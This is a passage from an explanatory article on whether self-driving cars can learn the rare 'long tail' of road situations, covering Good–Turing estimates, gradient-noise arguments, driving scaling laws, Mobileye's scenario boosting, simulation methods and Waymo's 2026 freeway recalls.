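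Engineers have to find and fix half the kinds of surprise to double the distance between surprises. That takes about 69 million miles of driving for the first of Koopman's two hypothetical cars, which has 100 kinds of surprise, and about 69 billion for the second, which has 100,000. The larger figure is about 230 times what Waymo had driven by October 2026. These estimates hold only if every fix works the first time and causes no new faults.

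The second case is worse than the power law in the table because it contains no common kinds. Under a power law, developers find and fix the common kinds early, so a fleet's first few million miles help a lot and later miles help progressively less. With b at 1.25 and perfect fixes, ten times the driving would make the average distance between surprises about 60% longer. Improvement would therefore keep slowing but not stop at Koopman's "ceiling". Even so, the tenth year of driving would achieve far less than the first.

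Good and Turing's method can distinguish Koopman's two cars long before 69 billion miles. At one surprise per million miles, each car has met about 300 surprises after 300 million miles. The first has met most of its 100 kinds of surprise several times and only about 15 of them exactly once, so the estimated chance that its next surprise will be a new kind is 5%. Nearly all of the second car's 300 surprises are of kinds it has met only once, so its estimated chance is close to 100%. A company with a log of that size could therefore tell which car its own resembles, provided it also logs repeats of the surprises it has already fixed.

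Koopman still expects data to help if engineers generalise from what they have recorded to whole classes of unusual situation. He also calls for systems that are robust when they meet something new.

### What the count leaves out

All these calculations depend on future traffic being like past traffic. If a new kind of event occurs once in 10 million miles, a fleet driving 3.3 million miles a week will meet it after about three weeks on average. If it occurs once in a billion miles, the average wait is almost six years, and the streets may have changed again by then. A large fleet can therefore keep up with the more common new kinds of event, but the list will never be complete. Good and Turing's estimate will be too low whenever a change in the law, the vehicles or people's habits has made the log out of date.

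The estimated unseen share also depends on how finely the developer describes its events. It is 100% if the descriptions are so detailed that all 10,000 events are unique, and zero if the developer puts them all in one category, such as "something odd in the road".

Published coverage figures have the same weakness. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorts recorded driving into classes with a tree of conditions, and measures coverage as the share of the tree's possible classes that have been observed. A situation the tree cannot distinguish from others will never show up as missing. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* reports an experiment with more than 200,000 motorway scenarios that reached 100% coverage under certain conditions, but the scenarios came from only 10 categories. The paper leaves measuring the completeness of the data to future work.

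It is probably best to count two situations as different kinds only when they call for different actions. A red lorry and a blue lorry stopped across a driveway would then be one kind, while a road worker and a pedestrian beside a stop sign would be two. The list would be much shorter than one based on appearance. But this method requires knowing the right action in each case, and for the strangest situations that may become clear only afterwards.

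The count also includes unseen kinds of events that a car might handle safely. If 12% of unusual events are of an unseen kind and the car handles 95% of those correctly by applying what it learned elsewhere, only 0.6% of unusual events are both new and mishandled. People depend on this kind of transfer. Someone who drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime has about a 6% chance of ever meeting an event that occurs once in 10 million miles, so nearly everyone who meets one has never met one before.

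This objection weakens any argument that a car is dangerous just because it hasn't seen a large share of situations. It does not refute Koopman, because he counts only unsafe surprises, which leaves out the new situations that a car handles well. But it does mean that the length of his list depends on the car as well as the road, since a system that is better at applying what it has learned to new situations has fewer kinds of unsafe surprise, even if it has driven no further.

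Developers can measure transfer to unfamiliar situations by removing every example of one kind of situation from the training data and then testing the system on that kind. The result may overestimate how well the system handles rarer situations, because developers can only run this test on kinds common enough for somebody to have recorded.

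## Why do models learn so slowly from the rare cases they do see?

Recording a rare event does not guarantee that a model will learn from it. Most driving models learn by gradient descent. The training software measures the model's error on a small random batch of examples, then calculates how much a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) would raise or lower that error. Together, these values are called the gradient. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with new batches, often millions of times.

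A batch is a sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset. If a case makes up one in a million examples and each batch contains 512, the case turns up about once in 2,000 steps. In the other steps, unrelated examples change the same parameters.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call this difficulty the "curse of rarity". In the 2024 *Nature Communications* version of their paper, they argue that it arises because dangerous situations are rare and traffic takes many variables to describe, whether or not those situations form a long tail. In perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods of rebalancing data only work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

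Their mathematical argument compares two ways of estimating the gradient. Let Yᵢ be the gradient that example i gives for one parameter, let n be the number of examples, and let ρ be the share of examples that are safety-critical. The usual estimate averages over everything:

μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

The alternative counts the gradient of every ordinary example as zero:

μ₂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ·Bᵢ

where Bᵢ is 1 if example i is critical and 0 if it is not. Liu and Feng prove that both estimates are right on average, but that the variance of μ₁ is at least 1/ρ times the variance of μ₂. If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary examples multiply the variance by at least a million.

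The proof requires the gradients of the ordinary examples to average zero, so that leaving them out doesn't change the expected gradient. It also requires the squared size of a gradient to be unrelated to whether the example is critical, so that E[Y²B] = ρE[Y²]. The variance of a single term in μ₂ is then ρE[Y²] − μ², where μ is the true gradient. Since ρ is at most 1, this can't exceed ρ(E[Y²] − μ²), which is ρ times the variance of a single term in μ₁.

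To turn the theorem into an amount of data, suppose every critical example gives the same gradient g, so that the true gradient is ρg. The standard error of μ₁ is about g/√n, which falls to ρg only when n reaches 1/ρ². The standard error of μ₂ is about g√(ρ/n), so n has to reach only 1/ρ. For a one-in-a-million case, that means a trillion examples with μ₁ and a million with μ₂. But it still takes a million examples, on average, to find one critical case, so ignoring the ordinary examples removes noise from the training but doesn't reduce the driving needed to find a critical case.

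The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together when a model learns by imitation. Liu and Feng say the assumption about size holds best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. But at that stage the gradients of ordinary examples don't average zero, because the model hasn't yet learned to stay in its lane. Later they roughly average zero, but if the model predicts ordinary driving well, they are also small and add little noise. Liu and Feng reply that neither assumption has to hold exactly. Even so, the curse is severe only if ordinary examples still produce large gradients that cancel out once the model has learned what it can from those examples.

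They propose three remedies, which developers could combine:

- **Train on more critical data.** This requires a good definition of "critical". Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough, because a model also needs near misses in which the car escaped. The part of a crash recording before any danger appears may teach it nothing.
- **Improve generalisation and reasoning.** People learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, so a model with broader knowledge might manage without many examples of each danger. Liu and Feng see promise in large language and vision-language models, but note that these hallucinate.
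- **Make dangerous situations rarer.** Roadside sensors could detect what a car's own sensors can't, and formal methods could rule out some unsafe manoeuvres in advance.

*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Feng co-wrote, tests a version of the first remedy. The researchers trained a model to predict failures by first discarding the obviously safe examples and then concentrating on the harder ones. The model beat standard methods on data in which safe examples outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to one. However, the tasks were landing a simulated spacecraft and keeping a two-legged robot upright, which are far simpler than driving in traffic.

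### Signal and noise in the tail

Ordinary driving may well keep producing large gradients because it is ambiguous. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an article on Mobileye's website, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out that a driver often has several safe choices, such as merging left or right, but the recording shows only one. Even if a model has correctly learned that drivers go each way half the time, each new recording still pushes it towards the way that driver went.

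They analyse a small artificial network. Nine-tenths of its training examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, and each example shows one of the two at random. The other tenth are many rare cases, each with one right answer. A rare case of probability p has a parameter that stores its answer, and training runs for T steps with one example per step.

Every sighting of the rare case pushes this parameter the same way. There are about pT sightings, so the signal grows as pT.

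Each common example pushes the model in a random direction. If the inputs have d dimensions, each push has a size of about 1/√d along any one of them. The pushes partly cancel, so T of them add up to only about √T times the size of one, and the noise along any one dimension grows as √(T/d).

Dividing the signal by the noise gives p√(Td). The model can learn the case reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

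T ≈ 1/(dp²)

With d = 10,000, the requirement works out as follows:

| Share of examples | Steps needed | Sightings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 |

Rarity therefore slows learning in two ways. A case that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to turn up, and the model also needs 100 times as many examples of it. Both effects apply together only when the case has a probability below 1/d, here one in 10,000. For more common cases, the formula gives less than one required example, so the constraint is how long the case takes to appear at all.

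Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) divided 5.6 million miles of driving into 541 million overlapping training examples, or about 97 a mile. At that rate, a case that makes up one in 100 million examples would occur about once in a million miles, if each occurrence gave one example. A fleet would have a 95% chance of recording it at least once in about 3 million miles, but would need to drive about 10 billion miles to collect enough examples for the model to learn it.

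By the same calculation, a kind of event must have a probability above 1/√(dT) for the model to have learned it after T examples, whereas a probability above 1/T is enough for the model to have seen it. Under the heavy-tailed power law used earlier, the share of events that the model has not learned is then proportional to T^(−(b−1)/(2b)). This exponent is half that of the unseen share, so the factor by which the data must grow for any given improvement is squared. If b is 2, cutting the unlearned share to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for the unseen share. If b is 1.25, it takes 10 billion times as much, compared with 100,000 times.

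### How much of this carries over to real roads?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction rules out generalisation. They suggest choosing the right answer to each rare case independently at random, so knowing the answers to a thousand cases doesn't help with the next. On roads like that, reasoning wouldn't help either, and even an experienced driver would do no better than chance in a new situation. People do much better than that, so real rare cases must have some structure. Those who hope that models will generalise are betting that models can learn this structure.

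There is some evidence that models can handle scenarios missing from their training data by combining skills learned from others. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted a large set of recordings into 23 types of scenario and kept two out of the training data: steering round an obstacle on a fast road, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 training examples, the model did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap had narrowed sharply, and the model did better on the fast-road obstacles than on some types it had trained on. It had learned to drive fast and to steer round obstacles at low speed, and it could combine the two. Those skills combine easily, though. Koopman's example of a hand on a stop-sign pole is a harder test, because the combination changes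 what the car should do.

The noise term is also open to question. The article's appendix describes an ideal network that handles every case correctly, in which each hidden unit switches on only for its own group of rare cases. A unit that is off receives no gradient, so common examples would no longer disturb what that network had learned about rare ones. The estimate therefore seems to describe training before the network has learned to tell common and rare cases apart. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't prove that learning to do so must take 1/(dp²) steps.

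Even if the formula is right, a developer can change p, the case's share of the training data. Discarding 99% of the ordinary examples would raise that share from one in 100 million to about one in a million, and reduce the number of sightings needed from 10,000 to 100. The developer would first have to find those sightings among all the recordings. Mobileye sells driving technology that competes with pure end-to-end imitation, and the article ends by directing readers to the company's own method for avoiding the problem.

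As evidence that real systems learn this slowly, the article cites the "Chinchilla law" for language models. It gives the law as error falling in proportion to T^(−α), with α below 0.1, so that cutting the error to a hundredth would take 10²⁰ times as much data. This doesn't match the original. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained the language model Chinchilla, proposed the formula

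loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is a floor that the loss can't go below, because even a perfect model can't know exactly which word a writer will choose next.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, gives the original exponents as 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text with the two exponents set equal and got 0.35 for both. With a data exponent of 0.28, cutting the part of the loss that comes from limited data by a factor of 100 would take about 10 million times as much text, which is 13 orders of magnitude less than the article's figure.

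An exponent below 0.1 may come from treating the whole loss as error. Part of the loss, called the floor, measures how unpredictable writing is, and a model that reaches it isn't making mistakes. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text, the formula gives a loss of about 1.92, including the floor of 1.69. Ten times as much text would nearly halve the part that comes from limited data but reduce the total by less than 4%. The derivation doesn't depend on the Chinchilla figures, but it has much less support from real systems without them.

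### Scaling laws measured on driving models

Several groups have measured how driving models improve with more data, using two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the model's plan with what a human driver did in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next, so its mistakes can build up.

In open-loop tests, more data keeps reducing error, but by less and less. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained on between 10,000 and 4 million examples. They found that error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so ten times as much data cut it by about 35%. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia trained on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They found an exponent of about 0.4, but only for the part of the error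 above a floor that more data wouldn't remove. The two exponents aren't directly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues fitted no floor.

Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving their model's three-second forecast by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving data, and that a 5% improvement would take 273,000. Their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would improve it by only about 7%. However, these estimates apply to a small network. A larger and deeper network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, and the reduction in data needed was greatest for lane changes, the least common manoeuvre they measured. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that depth makes the noise problem worse, but this comparison suggests otherwise.

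Closed-loop results are less consistent. Naumann and colleagues tested models on simulated motorways with little traffic. The models stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and still left the road about once a kilometre, which the researchers attribute partly to the compounding errors of imitation learning. Zheng and colleagues found that navigation scores rose steadily with more data, while gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

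Baniodeh and colleagues, however, found that closed-loop failures kept falling as a power law of total computing power, again above a floor. They trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, increasing model size along with the data. They counted a scenario as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. They credit their result to changing only the scale of one simple design. It may also have helped that their models received the positions of other road users, while the models at Nvidia and Li Auto worked from raw sensor data.

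Their study also suggests that driving models need more data than language models. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left more computing power for processing training examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because models need more data to capture uncommon driving behaviour.

### Do rare scenarios improve more slowly?

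Naumann and colleagues compared manoeuvres of different frequency. Performance improved with an exponent of 0.413 for staying in lane, which made up 91.8% of their data, and 0.348 for lane changes, which made up 3%. Halving the error above the floor therefore takes about 5.4 times as much data for staying in lane and 7.3 times as much for lane changes. The difference is in the direction that the noise argument predicts, but it is modest, and lane changes are also harder than staying in lane. Lane changes are also too common, at 3% of driving, to count as rare in the sense that matters here.

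Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied near-collisions in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained models on nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, and their imitation model's performance levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. They then trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside each model to extract its prediction of where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later.

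With more data, the imitation model got better at anticipating vehicles going straight, but improved much less on vehicles turning or reversing. It also learned to ignore distant vehicles. But in near-collisions, the models often picked out the dangerous vehicle too late, a weakness that average scores had hidden. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a model's internal prediction, its plan became safer, so late prediction probably contributed to the unsafe plans.

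Models may also learn more from each example if they have more to predict. Predicting the next camera image means predicting thousands of numbers, compared with only a few for a driver's path. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and can output language and a driving path. The models were tested on 100 difficult scenarios as their training data grew from 700,000 to 70 million frames. With the added data, one model's path error fell by 4% when it trained on drivers' actions alone and by 34% when it also learned to predict images. In a second model, which encoded images differently, path error fell by just over 20% either way, but predicting images reduced its collision rate by 16% at the larger data size. A plateau can therefore come from the training task as well as from the data.

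The benefit of extra data also depends on what it contains. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided driving clips into groups, for example by city, and estimated the gain from adding n clips of each group as a(1 − e^(−n/τ)), where a is the most the group can contribute and τ sets how quickly its benefit levels off. By always adding clips from the group with the largest expected gain, they needed 42% fewer clips to match the result of training on all the data. *OpenLongTail* (2026) similarly found that synthetic driving video helped more when its source footage resembled the rare situations in question.

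In the most direct test of learning from extra rare examples, Zheng and colleagues kept the training set at 2 million examples and increased the share of two types of scenario that their model handled badly. Average path error fell from 0.79 to 0.59 on one type when its examples increased from 643 to 2,569, and from 0.79 to 0.53 on the other when its examples increased from 4,972 to 21,836. These reductions correspond to exponents of about 0.20 and 0.27, slightly higher than the 0.188 for the data as a whole, so neither type was unusually slow to learn once the model had more examples of it.

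But even the 643 examples were about one in every 3,000 in the training set. With d = 10,000, the Mobileye formula predicts no noise penalty for a case that common. The experiment is good evidence that adding examples of moderately rare scenarios helps, but testing the formula would require cases hundreds of times rarer.

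## Can rare cases be found or simulated instead of waited for?

If extra examples of a rare scenario make a model better at handling it, developers need to get them without driving for years. They can search the recordings they already have, or train directly against their model's worst failures. They can also make a simulator produce dangerous situations more often than they occur on real roads, or generate scenes that no camera has filmed.

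### Searching the logs

Large fleets record far more driving than anyone can watch. Mobileye, for example, receives uploads every day from more than 8 million vehicles. The simplest way to search these recordings is to save clips in which something measurable happened, such as hard braking or a large difference between the model's plan and what the driver did. This method finds moments of trouble but doesn't describe them, so an engineer can't use it to search for more of the same kind.

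Searching by meaning solves that problem. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how Mobileye indexes millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) writes a description of about 120 words, scores the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity, and records categories such as weather and junction type. The index also holds an embedding of every clip, frame and object. An embedding is a list of numbers, and similar things have similar embeddings. An engineer can search for "person lying in the road", restrict the results to night-time clips with a rarity score above 6, and then find other clips whose embeddings are close to that of a good result.

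False alarms are a problem when the target is very rare. Suppose one clip in a million shows a fallen rider, and a search picks out 99% of those clips but also 0.1% of all the others. In 100 million clips, it will find 99 of the 100 fallen riders and about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one result in 1,000 shows a fallen rider. That share is still a thousand times higher than in the raw log, and a slower, more accurate model can check 100,000 clips with much less computation than 100 million.

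A search can also miss clips that the index describes badly. If the vision-language model labels a lit firework as litter, a search for fireworks will probably miss the clip.

The best evidence that this kind of selection improves driving is still a test by Zheng and colleagues of their own model. They added more examples of two types of scenario that the model handled badly, and it improved on both. Both types were far more common than a fallen rider.

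### Training against the worst failures

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, which gives a developer little reason to fix rare failures. Suppose fallen riders make up one in 100,000 examples, and the model's loss is 0.9 on them and 0.01 on everything else. Eliminating the loss on fallen riders would lower the average by 0.000009. Cutting the loss on all other examples by just 0.1% would lower it slightly more, by about 0.00001.

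An older technique called boosting repeatedly increases the weight of the examples that a model gets wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see two problems with using it for driving. A single mislabelled image can dominate the training, because its weight keeps growing as long as the model's correct answer doesn't match the label. The training set may also contain too few variations of a rare scenario for the model to learn from.

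Their alternative, scenario boosting, looks for the worst kind of situation instead of the worst single example. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over s in S of E ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, S is a set of named scenario classes, and s is one of them, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". The expectation E is an average over variations (x, y) of that scenario, which come from a generator G(s). The term ℓ(f_θ(x), y) is the loss when the model sees x and the right answer is y. So the formula finds the class with the worst average loss and adjusts the model to reduce it. One mislabelled image has little effect on the average for its class.

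An agent called Meteor, which Mobileye built around vision-language models, chooses the classes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate its loop with a model that overlooks some pedestrians:

1. Meteor examines the current model's failures on the training set and proposes an explanation. Here, the model seems to miss people when bulky clothing or something in the foreground hides their head or legs.
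2. It writes search queries that should turn up more failures if the explanation is right, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It runs the queries on the indexed recordings, ranks the results again and keeps the most informative ones.
4. It tests the current model on those clips. If the loss is much worse than average, the failure is reproducible and Meteor accepts the explanation.
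5. It passes the clips on for training. If there are too few real ones, a simulator called Genario makes synthetic versions and varies the light, the weather and the position of obstacles.

The process then starts again with the retrained model.

Mobileye's method deliberately ignores unrepeatable "black swans". This is sensible if repeatable failures cause most of the danger. But nearly every failure of Koopman's second hypothetical car would look like a black swan. Meteor could help that car only if a broader description grouped thousands of its 100,000 kinds of surprise into one class that the model could learn.

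The objective could also focus on the wrong class. In very dense fog, even a perfect model's predictions of what was ahead would often be uncertain, so fog might stay the worst class however long the model trained on it. A developer could avoid this by ranking classes by how much their loss can still fall, but would first have to estimate that amount.

Neither of Mobileye's two articles on Meteor reports results on rare scenarios kept out of training. A convincing test would set aside some of the clips for each named failure, preferably from other countries or later months, and compare the model's performance on them before and after retraining. It would also check whether fixing one type of failure had made another worse.

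### Making danger more common in a simulator

Simulated miles are cheap, but if simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling is a way round this. The tester makes a dangerous behaviour more common than it really is, then corrects for the change by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the simulation

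Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the car being tested hits it in 10% of those cases. The probability of a crash is one in 100,000 per encounter. Estimating that probability to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs of ordinary random simulation.

Now suppose the tester makes the vehicle ahead brake violently in half of the runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 include violent braking and about 100 of them end in a crash, so the estimate is

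(100 × 0.0002) / 2,000 = 0.00001

This is the right answer, with about the same 10% uncertainty, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

Knowing which behaviour to exaggerate is much harder in real traffic. Each nearby driver makes a new decision every moment, and a crash may happen only if two of them make a mistake at the same time. The weights also multiply from one moment to the next, so if the tester exaggerates everything throughout long runs, a few of those runs end up with enormous weights and make the estimate unreliable.

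In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations. They removed the safe moments from the training sequences and joined the dangerous ones together, so the drivers learned almost entirely from the latter. The "curse of rarity" paper, which Feng co-wrote, uses the same idea of ignoring uninformative examples. The simulated drivers mostly behaved like the human drivers in recorded traffic, but they learned when to attempt a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to choose.

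The researchers then drove a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They reported that their method evaluated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would. O'Kelly and colleagues' 2018 method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation on a motorway scenario.

These figures describe how quickly a tester can measure a crash rate, but they don't show that a car drives better afterwards. A developer could train on the crashes such a simulator finds, but would still need a separate test on rare cases the simulator had not produced.

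The weights are also only as accurate as the traffic model they are based on. If real drivers brake violently ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated probability of that kind of crash will be ten times too low. Weighting also can't account for events the model is unable to generate, such as a man running into the road and lighting a firework.

### Generating scenes that nobody filmed

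A world model is a learned simulator that generates ways a scene could unfold, often as realistic sensor data. A developer can use one to create situations that its fleet has never recorded.

Waymo described its own world model in *The Waymo World Model* in February 2026. The company adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of video, which included many things that Waymo's cars have never filmed. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) as well as camera images, because the cars use both.

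Engineers can use a written prompt to change the weather or time of day in a simulation, or to describe a new scene. They can use a layout to specify the road, the traffic signals and what other road users do. They can also give the simulated car different driving commands, for example to see what would have happened if it had pulled out instead of giving way. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded on that road.

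Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The company used them to demonstrate the simulator and did not report how training on such scenes had changed its cars' driving. Two months later, one of its cars drove into flood water in San Antonio. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo had trained on generated floods by then, but being able to generate a situation doesn't mean the cars have been prepared for it.

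The best evidence from other groups is the *OpenLongTail* result on synthetic video, where the benefit depended on the source footage. Li and colleagues' experiment supports image prediction as a training task, but provides little evidence about how well a car learns by practising in generated scenes.

A simulation can also look realistic but get the outcome wrong. A generated flood may look right even if the simulated car drives through water that would carry a real one away, and a model trained on such scenes will learn to drive through floods. Generated scenes also have no human driver to copy, so someone has to decide what the right action is.

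Simulated people are a more serious problem, because they behave only as the simulator has learned that people behave. If nearly all the pedestrians in its training data step back when a car edges forward, a car that practises in the simulator will learn to edge forward into crowds. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards whatever works in the simulator. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, cutting in will score well. Waymo has an advantage over newer companies because its logs record how people behave around cars with no driver. But people may behave differently again as those cars become more common.

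### Is the long tail "enumerable"?

Each of these methods has to start from a case that occurred in the logs, that a person imagined, or that a model generated. Meteor starts from failures on the training set, Genario starts from what Meteor finds, and a generated scene starts from somebody's prompt or video.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are more optimistic, and argue that the long tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Their examples include passengers spilling out of a bus, double parking and an aeroplane on the road.

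Language models make the starting point less of a limit than it was in 2018, when Koopman described his two cars. Their training text covers far more strange events than any fleet has filmed. A developer could ask one for 10,000 strange things that might happen at a junction, simulate them all and see which ones the car handles badly. The list would probably include an aeroplane on the road, and perhaps a disco ball. It would be less likely to include problems that only robotaxis have, such as a queue of identical cars all confused by the same thing, because few people had written about that before it happened.

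The claim that the tail is enumerable is also partly true by definition. In scenario boosting, a reproducible error is "simply a scenario the VLRM agent can name" (VLRM is Mobileye's term for a visual-language-reasoning model). If the agent can't name a repeated failure, the failure doesn't count as reproducible and never enters S. The objective uses the worst class in S, so a good score means only that the model does well on the listed classes. Adding classes can only raise the worst loss or leave it unchanged.

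Mobileye could test the claim with the Good–Turing estimate. It would calculate what share of the failures Meteor had accepted belonged to classes seen only once, and publish how that share changed as the log grew. If the share fell close to zero, the tail could be enumerated for practical purposes, at least at the level of detail Meteor uses. If it fell only slowly, as it would with a heavy tail, new classes would keep appearing for as long as anyone extended the log.

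It is easier to accept the weaker claim that Meteor may be able to give Mobileye a steady supply of real, repeatable failures to fix, even if the list never ends. That would be better than waiting for each failure to happen on the road again. We still wouldn't know whether a failure stays fixed after a developer identifies and repairs it.

### A named failure on the freeway

Waymo spent much of 2026 trying to stop its cars from driving into freeway construction zones. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures", according to its recall filing with NHTSA.

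On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The April and May events both involved freeway construction zones, but the failures were different enough that a single repair probably wouldn't fix both. In April, the cars missed signs on the ramps to planned closures, a problem a developer can partly address by adding the closures to its map. In May, the cars were already on the freeway and crossed a line of cones, partly because the software could prioritize avoiding another hazard over staying out of the construction zone. Better information about planned closures would do little to prevent that.

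Waymo's June recall (26E035) covered 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system. The new software recognised construction zones better and prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards. Waymo also prepared for some cars to enter a zone despite the repair. The software slowed a car that detected it might be inside one and improved its response to emergency vehicles there, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered.

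The published dates for the end of the freeway pause differ by about five weeks. In its original filing with NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo only outlined the remedy and promised an update once it was in use. In the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo reported that it began installing the software on 16 June, "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that robotaxis started returning to freeways on 29 July, in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow.

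Both dates can be right if the cars first returned to freeways without public passengers. The filing refers to "freeway operations", whereas Waymo's July announcement was about routes for riders. This is the most likely explanation, though Waymo does not seem to have confirmed it. If so, driverless freeway operation stopped for about five weeks and public freeway rides for about ten. Waymo said the resumed rides would include areas with construction, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*.

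Koopman was already sceptical in June. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he counted 13 events and noted that this was the third problem a quick fix had failed to stop, after flooded roads and stopped school buses. He argued that temporary operating restrictions are hard to get right because nobody can track every hazard in real time, and asked whether Waymo's shift towards end-to-end learning had made its software harder to repair. He also wrote that Waymo had not yet identified a remedy. That fairly reflected the original filing, but the amended one shows that installation of the remedy had started the day before.

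### The second recall

The June remedy, a full software recall, didn't end the problem either. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describing Waymo's second filing (26E086), reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

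California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken in response to the May events. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that after the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

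Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the company's sixth-generation system, which the first recall did not cover. According to Rivers, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

The two recalls show that the June software did not eliminate the failure, but not whether it reduced the rate. The filings describe 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo has not published the freeway miles its cars drove in each period, but it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet was larger by the autumn. The rate fell by more than 70% if the cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn period, but it may have risen if they drove fewer. Waymo called the incidents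 "largely isolated", which is hard to reconcile with 11 in less than six weeks, although it also reported that none caused a collision or injury.

The recalls also don't show whether scenario boosting works, because the filings don't describe how Waymo changed its software. The company may have added training examples, generated synthetic construction zones, rewritten a rule or done all three. Mobileye could reasonably argue that a tool like Meteor would have separated the cases where cars missed ramp signs from those where they crossed cones before Waymo designed a remedy.

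But freeway construction is common, so Waymo should have been able to collect plenty of examples, and by June it knew which failure it was trying to fix. Part of the fault was how the software prioritised hazards. More clips of cones can help a car recognise a closed lane, but they help less with deciding whether to enter it when something else on the road also looks dangerous, unless the clips include that conflict and show the right choice.

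According to Potter, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards to get the California restriction lifted. This requirement is much broader than fixing the failure named in either recall.

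## What is the case for general reasoning?

Targeted data and simulation can prepare a car for situations that someone has recorded, imagined or generated. The argument for general reasoning is that a car needs it to handle the rest.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), 40 metres behind a car with a mattress on its roof. One corner of the mattress has started to lift in the wind, and a loose strap is flapping beside it.

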